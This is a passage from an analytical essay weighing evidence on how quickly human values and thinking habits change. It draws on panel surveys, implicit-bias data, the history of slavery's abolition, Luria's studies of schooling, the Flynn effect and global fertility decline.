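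The appeal to civil rights bears on Katja Grace's distinction between basic values and means. Someone who always believed in equal treatment and came to think it covered gay couples has changed a judgement and kept the value behind it. But someone who goes from thinking gay sex is always wrong to thinking there is nothing wrong with it has also given up a moral rule, one that many people held for its own sake.

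### Most adult opinions are settled

To see directly whether individuals change, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly, in a panel, instead of new people every year. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 items on opinions, beliefs and habits from GSS panels from 2006 to 2014. The adults in each panel were interviewed three times over four years.

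With three rounds of interviews, researchers can tell a lasting change from a passing one. Someone who changed her mind between the first and second interviews should give the new answer again at the third. Someone who misread the question or was in an odd mood will tend to go back to her old answer. If all the changes were passing, answers from the first interview would predict those from the third as well as answers from the second do.

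One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If those changes were random variation around settled views, about half of these people, or 129, would have repeated the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change on this question, and three-quarters of the other questions showed less.

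About 40% of the items showed no lasting change. Lasting change occurred in less than 1% of the sample for most items, and in no more than 5% for any item. Views on race, gender, family and civil liberties were mostly settled before people entered the survey at eighteen. People could still change whether they called themselves liberal or conservative in their twenties, but not after thirty.

Gay rights were the most striking exception. Answers to all six questions about them showed lasting change, at a time when Barack Obama and other leading Democrats were declaring their support for same-sex marriage. People also made lasting changes in their party affiliation and in habits that involve others, such as going to church. Confidence in the executive branch changed too, but mainly because the country had a new president. By contrast, opinion on legalising marijuana shifted considerably in the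 same years mostly because younger people replaced older ones.

Kiley and Vaisey think that attitudes to gay rights changed so fast because the issue had so much public attention. Attention is limited, so only a few beliefs could change at that speed at one time. If they are right, the speed of this one change doesn't show that a whole system of values could change as quickly.

Their method has a serious weakness. If everyone's views shift equally in the same direction, people's relative positions stay the same, and the model treats the shift as background. It would therefore miss the effect of a technology that changed the whole population equally. Four years is also a short time. If a different 1% of adults made a lasting change every two years, a quarter of the population would have changed after fifty years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer-running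 panels and challenges the conclusion that adults rarely change, pointing to shifts that follow major life events. Still, according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, sociologists now largely agree that lasting change is rare for most opinions.

How long people live limits how fast those opinions can change. Even if every new adult favoured something that every departing adult opposed, turnover of 2% a year would raise support by only 2 percentage points a year. After a decade of the fiftyfold faster growth that Hanson expects, only about a fifth of the adult population would be new. Technology could widen the gap between young and old, but the 2-point figure already assumes the largest possible gap, and if technology lengthened lives it would slow turnover further. Human values could keep up with such an economy only if existing adults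 changed their minds, perhaps through persuasion by chatbots.

### Bias tests and the reversal since 2020

Project Implicit is a website where volunteers take tests of bias. It measures *explicit* bias by asking people which of two groups they prefer, on a scale from –3 to +3, where 0 means no preference. It measures *implicit* bias with a timed sorting task. The task records a bias against gay people if a person sorts faster when "gay" shares a key with "bad" and "straight" shares one with "good" than when the pairs are swapped.

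*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2022) used more than 7.1 million tests and found that every explicit bias it tracked fell between 2007 and 2020, by 22% for age and 98% for race. Implicit bias about sexuality, race and skin tone also fell. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) added 2.5 million respondents from 2021 to 2024. Positive scores in the table show a preference for the socially dominant group.

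| Attitude | Implicit: 2007 | 2021 | 2024 | Explicit: 2007 | 2021 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexuality | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 | –0.04 | –0.01 |
| Skin tone | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Disability | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Body weight | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

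Up to 2021, people reported less bias about age, disability and weight, but the bias measured by their reaction times stayed about the same or increased. Bias about sexuality fell by more than half on both measures. Biases about bodies may have deeper roots, or it may only be that no campaign against them ever got as much attention as the one for gay rights.

Average bias has risen slightly on every measure since 2021. Charlesworth and colleagues express the rises as percentages, which makes some of them look dramatic. The 79% rise in explicit race bias, for example, was a shift from a slight preference for Black people to almost no preference. Implicit bias on sexuality has risen by about a twentieth of its earlier fall. The failed forecast is more striking, since this bias would have fallen by another 44% if past trends had continued. For the population as a whole, the evidence that progress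 stopped is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reversed. UnHerd (2026) accused Charlesworth of overselling her results in a newspaper essay that described a sharp reversal, and the averages partly support that complaint.

However, the averages combine opposite trends among conservatives and liberals. Among conservatives, explicit bias against gay people rose from 0.82 to 1.11 in four years. Liberals already preferred gay people slightly, and their preference grew. The respondents are volunteers, and many more of them are liberal than conservative. The team reweighted the data to keep the mix the same from year to year, but that mix doesn't match the country's.

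Gallup's representative polls point the same way. Fox 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) reports that the 2026 poll had only 1,001 respondents, but chance alone would seldom produce a six-point fall in support between two polls of that size. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) reports that support among Republicans fell from 55% in 2022 to 37%. That is faster than support had ever risen in the country as a whole, and far faster than generational replacement could produce. Some of the fall may come from supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the party, since adults do change parties.

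Politics looks like a better explanation for this reversal than human nature. A biological bias against homosexuality might re-emerge once the pressure for acceptance eased, but it should affect liberals and conservatives alike, and their attitudes moved in opposite directions. Charlesworth and colleagues attribute the reversal to a combination of the pandemic, economic insecurity, political hostility and social media, but acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. They also tested simpler explanations, and found that internet searches about "sexual grooming" rose at about the same time as explicit bias, with no consistent sign that either led the other. Residents of states that had voted more heavily for Donald Trump in 2020 were more biased to begin with, but their bias did not grow any faster.

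Implicit bias on sexuality had been falling fastest among the youngest respondents, but since 2021 it has risen fastest among them, from 0.02 to 0.07, while older people's went from 0.26 to 0.27. The young are still much less biased, so generational replacement should continue to lower the average, though by slightly less than before.

### Countries moving apart

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries and found that countries' values moved apart between 1981 and 2022. This counts against the idea that growing wealth pushes every society towards the same values. The differences grew most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The values they tracked included whether people think homosexuality can be justified.

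Wealth does matter, because countries with similar incomes per person have tended to hold similar values throughout those forty years. But growing wealth doesn't always change values in the same direction. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024) compares Canada and Hong Kong, where wealth per person grew by similar amounts between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. The importance people placed on teaching children to work hard fell in Canada but rose in Hong Kong.

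Countries can move further apart in their attitudes even as almost all of them become more tolerant. If acceptance rises from 30% to 70% in one country and from 20% to 30% in another, the gap between them grows from 10 points to 40. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois research reveals global implicit bias trends and shifting views on LGBTQ+* describes tests in 33 countries that found a significant decline in bias against gay people.

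This divergence partly supports Hanson, since the attitudes of people with the same biology have grown further apart and have not yet converged again. But it is also evidence against treating "human values" as one quantity that changes at the speed of the world economy. Faster growth might lead Canada and Hong Kong to different values sooner.

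## The abolition of slavery and the part played by argument

AI can speed up a change in values only by speeding up something that causes such changes. If values follow wealth, faster economic growth would be enough to speed up the change. If good arguments change people's values, an AI that argues well could have a large effect. But if a change depends on a few organisers and lucky political timing, neither wealth nor argument would reliably bring it about. Most large societies accepted slavery for thousands of years, and then almost every country outlawed it in less than two centuries. Historians have debated for eighty years which of these causes explains its abolition.

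| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1772 | An English court rules that slaveholders may not ship slaves out of England |
| 1787 | Campaigners in London found a society to abolish the British slave trade |
| 1791 | Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, begin a revolution that ends slavery there |
| 1807 | Parliament bans the British slave trade |
| 1833 | Parliament votes to end slavery in most of the British Empire and to compensate slaveholders |
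| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery after the Civil War |
| 1888 | Brazil becomes the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery |
| 1981 | Mauritania becomes the last country in the world to abolish it by law |

It is less obvious which value changed. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown points out that almost every ethical system has described slavery as against nature, yet people still justified it or accepted it as how the world worked. He compares this to his own meat-eating, which he thinks is indefensible. On his account, many people disapproved of slavery long before 1787, and what changed was that they began to act on their disapproval.

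The abolitionists also extended to everyone a protection that people had long claimed for their own kind. Medieval Christians massacred one another but did not think it right to enslave fellow Christians, and Islamic law forbade Muslims to enslave other Muslims. But the abolitionists did not extend much else. Brown says that nearly all of them expected freed people to go on working as before, that almost every European still believed in racial inferiority, and that the abolitionists took no interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves.

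Enslaved people did not need persuading that their own enslavement was wrong, so abolition is mainly evidence about how values changed among people with the power to keep or end slavery.

### Was slavery dying anyway?

Eric Williams gave the most famous economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He thought that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies had become less profitable and because free-market ideas spread after American independence (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023, *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*). If he was right, abolition is a good example of values following the economy, as Hanson expects them to.

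In the 1970s economic historians checked the claim about profits and found that the Atlantic slave economy stayed profitable well into the nineteenth century. In the best-known rebuttal, *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher argued that Britain destroyed a thriving part of its own economy. The campaign also began when the slave trade was at its height. Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who had abandoned slavery because it no longer paid, although profits had fallen in some colonies, such as Barbados.

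Abolition could still have suited everybody else, even if slaveholders were making profits. By the 1820s a shrinking part of the British elite was committed to slavery, and most people who signed petitions against it had nothing to lose from abolition. Brown also thinks there were strategic reasons for the ban of 1807. He considers the economic question still open, because the campaign arose in the same country and at about the same time as the Industrial Revolution, and he would like a new generation of historians to re-examine the connection.

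The Quakers were a Protestant group with no fixed creed and no priesthood to suppress dissent, and they valued peace and simple living. Some of them began to question slavery in the 1680s. In Pennsylvania and its neighbours, slaves usually made up 5 to 10% of the population, and poor white people did the same kinds of work. By the 1770s, Quakers there had decided that slave owners could not remain members. Barbados also had many Quakers, but its economy depended on sugar and slaves, and others soon silenced the few Quakers who objected. The two places differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that people are more willing to accept an argument when their livelihood does not depend on what it condemns.

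Brown doubts the view, held by some people, that machines would eventually have ended slavery by making forced labour unnecessary. Slaves have done far more than plantation labour. They staffed the Roman bureaucracy, served in wealthy households and fought in armies, and slaveholders exploited many of them sexually. A modern service economy would have many such uses for people who could not refuse. Brown also doubts that growing wealth makes people more humane, since the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery.

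### An old argument finds a use

The idea of natural rights was centuries old by the time of the abolitionists, and lawyers in late Rome and the Middle Ages had taught that slavery was contrary to nature. If the argument had been enough, slavery would probably have ended much earlier.

In Brown's account, a dispute about taxes gave the argument against slavery its force. American colonists who objected to new laws from London first appealed to their rights as Britons, but this failed because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution. They turned to natural rights instead. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker campaigner in Philadelphia, then asked about the natural rights of slaves. British writers mocked the colonists as slaveholders who talked of liberty, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves.

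By blaming each other for slavery, the two sides began to treat it as a choice rather than a fact of life, though neither intended to free anyone. A people could now lose respect for owning slaves and gain it by opposing slavery. After Britain lost the war, its elite spent a few years wondering what had gone wrong with the empire, and critics of the slave trade got a hearing they had not had before.

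Most of those critics had other aims too. Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers wanted to strengthen their own identity. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important campaigner in England, hoped to make his name. Brown thinks people seldom act on a moral belief unless it connects with other things they care about, and he does not think these aims made the critics insincere.

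Parliament's decisions also depended on events that had little to do with slavery. After the prime minister William Pitt died in 1806, the next government included several long-standing opponents of the slave trade. It lasted only about a year, but abolishing the trade was one of the few things its members could agree on. The Reform Act of 1832 later widened the electorate and brought in new members of Parliament who were much more open to the campaigners than the old ones had been. As with cohort replacement, the outcome changed partly because different people were being counted, which didn't require any slaveholder to change his mind.

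All this supports Hanson's view, in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, that reason has had "only a modest influence" on changes in values. But it supports him better on the timing of abolition than on its direction. The idea of natural rights was already available when the colonists and their critics began attacking each other, and both sides used it. That idea gave people a reason to free slaves. If the two sides had argued over honour or religious loyalty instead, the quarrel might have had a different effect on slavery.

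Brown now gives ideas more weight than he did in *Moral Capital*. Lawyers had long defended slavery as a merciful alternative to killing prisoners captured in a just war. In the mid-eighteenth century, educated people came to find this argument ridiculous, partly because of the French philosopher Montesquieu. Its loss did not free any slaves, but it left slavery's defenders with little justification beyond their own profit.

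Good arguments against slavery were never scarce, so an AI that produced more of them in 1750 would probably have achieved little. It might have achieved more by helping campaigners print pamphlets, collect signatures and find sympathetic politicians, at least after Britain's quarrel with its American colonies had made slavery a political issue.

### Might abolition never have happened?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown's research to argue that abolition was not inevitable. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes his view that abolition, "at least arguably, was significantly contingent", meaning that things could easily have gone otherwise. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the unusual circumstances after the American Revolution, while MacAskill stresses the choices that activists made.

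Brown thinks the least likely step was the emergence of a movement at all, since nobody had ever campaigned to abolish slavery as such. Once one existed, it lobbied Parliament for about fifty years, and eventual success became far more likely. He is not entirely consistent about the odds. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", but in the other interview he declined to call abolition unlikely or highly contingent. In both he rejects the idea that economic or cultural progress would have ended slavery by itself.

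Brown maintains that no country abolished slavery without the example or pressure of the British Empire, which after 1815 was the most powerful state in the world. If so, global abolition is closer to one decision that other countries copied than to a hundred separate ones. The fact that almost every country eventually abolished slavery is then weaker evidence that abolition was bound to happen than it would be if each country had decided independently. Haiti is an obvious exception to Brown's claim, because enslaved people there freed themselves while the British slave trade was still legal.

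Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) criticises MacAskill for crediting moral change with what revolution, war and payments to slaveholders achieved. This is a good objection to explaining abolition by persuasion. Haitian insurgents defeated their owners, the American government defeated the slave states in war, and the British government bought the slaveholders out. In each case slavery could end without the consent of those who had profited from it. Many of their descendants came to think slavery was wrong after growing up without it.

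Whether abolition was "contingent" also depends on the period considered. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. MacAskill is concerned with much longer periods, and Plant (2023) points out that the book's subtitle is "A million-year view". A delay of 150 years would have been a catastrophe for the people enslaved, but it would make little difference over a million years unless something then locked slavery in. MacAskill answers that moral progress may be so slow that, if history ran again, abolition might take centuries or even millennia longer. He also mentions how easily forced labour came back in Nazi Germany, which used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War. At the peak they did about a quarter of the country's work. This is good evidence that an advanced industrial economy can return to forced labour, but not of how long it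 would keep it, because Germany lost the war.

Even a lucky change can have lasting effects if it makes similar changes easier. Brown believes that the women's rights movement grew directly from the campaign against slavery, and that disgust at whipping on plantations helped turn people against flogging in the Royal Navy. If Brown is right, moral campaigns do not follow a random walk, because people learn from one success how to win the next and can cite it as a precedent.

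### What would the dead have said?

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most people of the past would, on reflection, endorse the end of slavery. This could be true even if Hanson is right that reflection did little to bring it about. A Roman might approve of abolition after hearing the case for it, even though politics and war ended slavery.

Another conversation Lantz paraphrases shows how hard this is to check. Scott Aaronson brought up a book by the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein that includes dialogues in which Plato visits the modern world. As Aaronson described it, her Plato instantly accepts modern ideas about women and race. Aaronson found that implausible, but he thought Plato might find our world ordinary after ten years here. Hanson said many people would attribute this to Plato being human. On their view, human minds would come to agree with ours after enough shared experience, while another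 kind of mind might drift away.

Ten years among us would give Plato time to think, but it would also put him under pressure to fit in. To separate the two effects, we would have to reverse the experiment and send a modern person to live in ancient Athens. If she came to find slavery ordinary, Plato's conversion would show only that people adapt to their surroundings. Something like the reverse trip happened when Britons left a country with hardly any slaves and settled in the Caribbean, where many of them became slaveholders.

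It is also unclear what counts as reflection. Someone has to decide which facts Plato hears, who explains them to him, and whether he considers slavery as a philosopher or as a man who stands to lose his household slaves, and these choices could change his verdict.

The best substitute is evidence from people who learned the facts during their own lives. Brown describes West African princes who traded in slaves until other traders captured them and shipped them to the Americas. The British later brought them to England, then sent them home to repair relations with their people. Although the princes knew better than almost anyone what slavery was like, they went straight back to selling slaves. Brown's explanation is that they thought slavery was wrong for people of their rank but suitable for others.

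Other cases are only a little more encouraging. Many eighteenth-century Britons were horrified to learn about the slave trade but did nothing. Slaveholders in the American South heard the arguments for decades and went to war to keep their slaves. The Quakers of Pennsylvania come closest to what Mowshowitz has in mind, because they debated slavery among themselves for about eighty years and decided against their own interests. But they were an unusual group who wanted to prove they were as devout as their grandparents.

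These cases make it plausible that many people of the past would have agreed, after reflection, that slavery is bad. Many already half believed it. It is much less certain that they would have endorsed freeing their own slaves.

### Concern for strangers

The princes' attitude is roughly what a common evolutionary account of morality would predict. That account holds that moral feelings spread among our ancestors because they helped members of a group cooperate, often against rival groups. It therefore predicts that people will care a great deal about their own group and little about outsiders. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that this account leaves too much unexplained. Hundreds of thousands of Britons, for example, signed petitions on behalf of enslaved people across an ocean who could do nothing for them in return.

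Buchanan and Powell suggest that people develop hostility to outsiders in response to danger, so it appears in some conditions and not in others. Similarly, in some species of water flea, a flea that detects chemical traces of a predator grows protective spines, while a genetically identical flea in safe water may grow none. For humans, the signs of danger would include infectious disease, violent neighbours and competition for scarce food. A culture can teach people to care about strangers where these signs are rare, but that concern shrinks again if they return or if leaders convince people that they have.

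Some of the history of abolition fits this well. Wyman-McCarthy notes that a conservative backlash against the French Revolution halted the British campaign for a time. Slaveholders in Barbados lived among people they controlled by terror, and they had reason to fear a revolt, so danger may explain the Quakers' silence there as well as money does.

But safety clearly isn't enough. Rome at its richest held enormous numbers of slaves, and Britain and France conquered much of Africa when they were among the most secure societies in the world. Recent American attitudes don't fully fit the theory either. Charlesworth and colleagues name the pandemic and economic insecurity among the likely causes of the rise in bias since 2021, but liberals lived through the same pandemic and became slightly warmer towards gay people. Buchanan and Powell can answer that safe conditions only make wider concern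 possible, and that culture and institutions have to bring it about. That is reasonable, though it makes the theory harder to refute.

If they are right, the human core contains a conditional disposition towards strangers, something like "care widely when safe and narrowly when threatened", rather than a fixed love or hatred of them. People everywhere could share that disposition and still hold opposite values because they live in different conditions. The disposition is a bias rather than a hard limit. A simple bias pulls a society back towards the same values whatever happens, but the values this one favours change as life becomes safer or more dangerous. A long period of safety could therefore change values a great deal without weakening the disposition, and a few frightening years might undo much of the change.

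A fair test would measure danger first, from records of disease, war and hunger, and only then look at how people treated outsiders. Otherwise researchers could too easily see a society turn cruel and conclude that its people must have felt threatened.

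## Schooling and the spread of abstract reasoning

Hanson's prediction covers ways of thinking as well as values. The best-documented change in how people think, at least before computers, came with the spread of schools. In 1931 and 1932 the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria took a team to remote parts of Uzbekistan and Kirghizia (now Kyrgyzstan), where the government was moving peasants onto collective farms and opening village schools. Some adults there had a year or two of schooling and many had none, so Luria could compare schooled and unschooled people from much the same culture.

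Luria avoided anything that looked like an exam. In his memoir, *The Making of Mind*, he describes long talks in tea houses and around campfires, during which his team introduced problems that resembled the riddles villagers already knew. Several people often worked on a problem together and argued about it while an assistant sat nearby and took notes. The interviewer then probed each answer, sometimes by mentioning another man who had supposedly answered differently.

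### Logs, hatchets and white bears

One task was to look at a set of drawings and pick out the things that were alike. Rakmat, an illiterate peasant of thirty, looked at drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet. Most educated people would leave out the log, because the others are tools. Rakmat kept all four, because a saw and a hatchet are no use without wood. When the interviewer told him that another man had put the three tools together, Rakmat guessed that the man already had plenty of firewood. But people with only a year or two of school, shown a camel, a sheep, a horse and a wagon, removed the wagon because the rest were animals.

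Khan (2014), in *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes*, reprints Luria's counts of how people sorted.

| Group | People | Sorted by practical use | Mixed the two | Sorted by category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illiterate peasants from remote villages | 26 | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Barely literate collective farm administrators | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Young people with one or two years of school | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

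The team also posed syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a third. In the best-known one, the interviewer said that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager replied that he had only seen a black bear, that each place has its own animals, and that only someone who had been to Novaya Zemlya could say. A young Uzbek who was listening then volunteered that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears must be white.

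All fifteen illiterate peasants in one group solved syllogisms about things they knew, such as where cotton grows, though six first needed a reminder to go by what the interviewer had said. When the subject was unfamiliar, two solved the problem at once, four did so after the reminder, and nine never did. The young farm officials with a little training solved both kinds without difficulty.

The villager rejected Luria's premise but reasoned correctly from one of his own. He believed that only someone who had seen a distant place could speak about it, and he had not seen this one, so he refused to answer.

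### A new ability or a new habit?

Luria thought that schooling and collective work had given people new ways of thinking. Michael Cole, the American psychologist who edited the English edition of Luria's findings, suggests in the *Foreword* (1976) that people were instead applying ways of thinking they already had to an unfamiliar kind of question. The disagreement matters because people can usually pick up or drop a habit more easily than an ability.

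Later experiments support Cole. Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005), in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, gave problems like Luria's to illiterate adults who had never been to school and to adults with a little schooling. With minimal instructions, both groups relied on their own experience. When the researchers asked them to imagine that the statements described a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the statements. Such a brief instruction could hardly have taught them logic, so they must already have had the ability.

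According to *Reasoning Across Cultures*, the psychologist Sylvia Scribner, who worked with Cole, proposed that school moves people from an "empirical bias", a tendency to rely on personal experience, to a "theoretical" approach of accepting a premise for the sake of argument.

Luria's evidence has other weaknesses. His groups were small, and they differed in age, sex and occupation as well as schooling. The men who ran collective farms may have got their jobs because they already thought in the way he was looking for, and he did not test people before and after they went to school. He also overstated his results. His memoir says that women at a teacher-training school used only geometric names for shapes, such as "circle", but the table that Khan reprints puts the share of such names at 85%. Spinuzzi (2023) mentions in a blog post that the psychologist Kurt Koffka, who joined the 1932 expedition,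 disputed some of the results.

Politics also interfered with the research. Cole writes that Luria was looking partly for evidence of the intellectual benefits of socialism. The peasants, questioned by strangers during collectivisation, may have thought it unwise to vouch for things they had not seen. Soviet critics attacked the findings in 1934 as an insult to the people Luria had studied, and his book did not appear until 1974. Cole calls the research "an extended pilot project" that nobody can repeat.

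Luria expected the differences to vanish as education spread. Glozman (2018), in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia*, tested thirty people in Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, all of whom had been to primary school. Some of the ten nomadic herders still sorted objects by situation, for example grouping a hat with a man and a dog because men wear hats made from dogs. None of the twenty villagers did. Glozman concludes that daily life matters more than level of education. If so, people can lose a habit learned at school, or never quite acquire it, if they have little use for it. But the study's figures need some caution, because it reports that 25% of the herders sorted this way, which would be two and a half people.

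### Reading and writing without school

People usually learn to read at school, so it is hard to tell whether reading or schooling changes their thinking. Scribner and Cole were able to study the two separately among the Vai of Liberia. The Vai invented their own script about 150 years before the study, and they teach it to one another without schools or professional teachers. Between a fifth and a quarter of Vai men could use the script, and they wrote letters, kept business accounts and listed the gifts that guests brought to funerals.

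Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, gave more than 700 Vai adults tests that included sorting and reasoning tasks. People with more years of school did better. But people who could read the Vai script did no better on these tasks than people who could not read at all, so literacy alone does not produce the kind of thinking Luria observed.

Scribner and Cole then looked for benefits closer to what Vai readers do every day. Because a letter has to make sense to somebody who isn't there, they taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it, without the board, to someone who had never seen it. Literate men gave much fuller explanations, both face to face and in a dictated letter. They also usually began by saying what the message was about, as Vai letters do.

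Vai script has no spaces between words and does not mark the tone of vowels, so readers often have to say a string of syllables aloud in different ways until it makes sense. Experienced readers were better than anyone else at understanding recorded sentences with pauses between syllables, but had no advantage when the pauses came between whole words.

Practice with the script therefore improved skills very similar to those it involved. School seems to have a broader effect, perhaps because it gives pupils many different problems and teaches them to treat each one as an example of a type. Schooled people who did well on one test of reasoning or abstraction tended to do well on the others, a pattern no other group showed. School isn't the only route to these skills, however, since on every task some people who could not read scored high.

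### Sorting by colour, then by shape

Children who have never been to school are now quite rare, but they provide some of the best recent evidence. Psychologists use the term *executive function* for the mental control that lets people resist an impulse, hold things in mind or switch between rules, and they usually assume that it develops the same way everywhere. For *The cultural construction of “executive function”* (2025), Kroupin, Davis and colleagues gave standard executive function tests to children in Britain, to Tsimane children in Bolivia with limited schooling, and to children in the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola. Some of the Kunene children went to good schools, and others had never been to school.

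In one test, children sorted cards by one feature, such as colour, and then had to switch to another, such as shape. Nearly all the British children over five switched. Among Kunene children over ten, 7 of the 20 without schooling kept sorting by the old rule, compared with 1 of the 41 who went to school. Adjusted for age and sex, the schooled Kunene children's odds of switching were nearly eight times those of the unschooled children. In another test, 91% of the schooled Kunene children could repeat at least two words in reverse order. Most of the unschooled children did not, even after hearing the instructions up to four times.

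Kroupin and colleagues do not think the unschooled children are slow. Ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, which is much harder than sorting cards. The team also cites research in which mostly unschooled adults did better than schooled Westerners on a less arbitrary test of flexible thinking. They have not confirmed that school causes the differences, and parents who send their children to school may differ from their neighbours in other ways.

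Culture could have a large effect on scores on these tests, even though differences in scores are highly heritable in at least some Western populations. Where every child goes to school, schooling may raise all the scores and yet explain very little of why one child does better than another.

### The Flynn effect

Scores on intelligence tests rose for most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Average scores don't show the rise because test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses that put the rise at about three points a decade. At that rate, an average person of a century ago would score about 70 by today's standards, lower than about 98% of people today. Half the people of that time would have scored even lower, so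 it is hard to believe that the tests measure only intelligence.

Flynn's explanation is that people acquired "scientific" habits of mind. They learned to sort things into abstract categories and to reason about imaginary cases, and intelligence tests reward both. On this reading, IQ scores reflect modern ways of thinking as much as cleverness. In his book *What Is Intelligence?*, Flynn illustrated the older way of thinking by paraphrasing Luria's interviews, including the one about white bears, as Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* recounts.

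First contact with school can explain only part of the rise in scores, though. In Luria's study, a year or two of school was enough for peasants to sort objects by category. But scores in Denmark were still rising between the 1950s and the 1980s, long after almost all Danish children had begun attending primary school. The later gains must have had other causes, such as longer schooling, different work or more practice with puzzles.

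The rise was also uneven. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* notes that scores rose about three points a decade in the United States and seven or eight in some countries. It also reports research in which abstract reasoning and vocabulary improved while rote calculation and visual-spatial skills declined. A change in mental habits would produce this sort of pattern. Better nutrition and less lead in the blood, two of the many other proposed explanations, would probably raise most scores together, though they may still account for part of the rise.

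American research on families does little to settle the question. According to *Family-level intelligence and maternal health*, several papers find that the Flynn effect appears mainly, though not only, between families, with families started later tending to score higher. That would fit almost any cause that siblings share, including their parents' education and their diet.

### When scores stop rising

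The trend has since reversed in many places. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012, and an analysis that found declines in 13 countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas.

Nordic armies have tested conscripts for decades, and *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reviews the research on these tests. Norwegian scores rose until the mid-1990s, when arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to decline sharply. Finnish scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell, and Danish scores were falling by the early 2000s.

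Two researchers blamed the Finnish decline on less intelligent people having more children. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because differences in family size change a population over generations, and Finnish scores went from rising to falling much faster. Researchers in Norway pointed to people's reliance on digital tools for arithmetic and to outdated vocabulary tests to explain the decline there, and rejected immigration as the explanation.

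A recruit who always uses a calculator may really have become worse at arithmetic, much as people who rely on chatbots might get worse at other things. But a recruit who doesn't recognise an obsolete word has lost very little, because everyday vocabulary changes between generations. A more recent Norwegian study attributes changes in scores to shifts in the tests themselves and to people specialising in different mental skills. Some of the earlier rise may likewise reflect growing familiarity with the tests.

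All this supports Hanson's view that humans are very plastic, at least in cognitive style, though none of these tests measured values. The evidence gives much weaker support to his claim that change will keep accelerating. Conscripts' scores fell in Norway and Denmark while both countries kept getting richer. Schooling also has limited room to grow, because once a country has all its children in school, it can only teach them for longer or teach them better.

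### What stayed the same

Sorting things by category and accepting a premise for the sake of argument became much more common within a generation or two. People seem to have been able to draw conclusions from a premise before then, since unschooled people could do it once they agreed to treat the premise as true.

The capacity of short-term memory may be another constant, even though scores on memory tests differ between cultures. Kroupin and colleagues read out lists of common words and asked the children to repeat them. Only 7 of the 207 children in Bolivia and Kunene recalled more than four words, compared with 27 of the 76 British children, who were the youngest group on average. Other research suggests that people can hold only about four items in mind unless they use a trick such as silently rehearsing the list, so the British children may have had the same capacity as the others and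 more practice with the tricks.

School alone doesn't seem to teach those tricks. After adjustment for age and sex, schooled Kunene children recalled only about 0.14 words more than unschooled ones, a difference that could easily be chance, while British children recalled about 1.2 words more than the schooled Kunene children. Growing up in an industrial society may provide the practice, or the British children may have been unusually good at such tests, since the researchers recruited them at a university science event. If memory capacity is the same everywhere, it is a much better candidate for a hard limit than any habit of reasoning, although people can get round it by rehearsing a list or writing it down.

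## The fall in family size

If biology fixes any human values, it should fix the desire for descendants, because natural selection favours whoever leaves the most of them. Yet most people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population.

The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts the world average at 2.2 births per woman in 2024, down from about 5 in the 1960s and 3.3 in 1990. A population with low mortality and no migration needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its size in the long run, a level demographers call *replacement*. Fertility is below 2.1 in 55% of countries and areas, which hold more than two thirds of the world's people and include India, China, the United States and Brazil. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world average at 2.3, presumably because the estimate is near 2.25 and the two publications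 round it differently.

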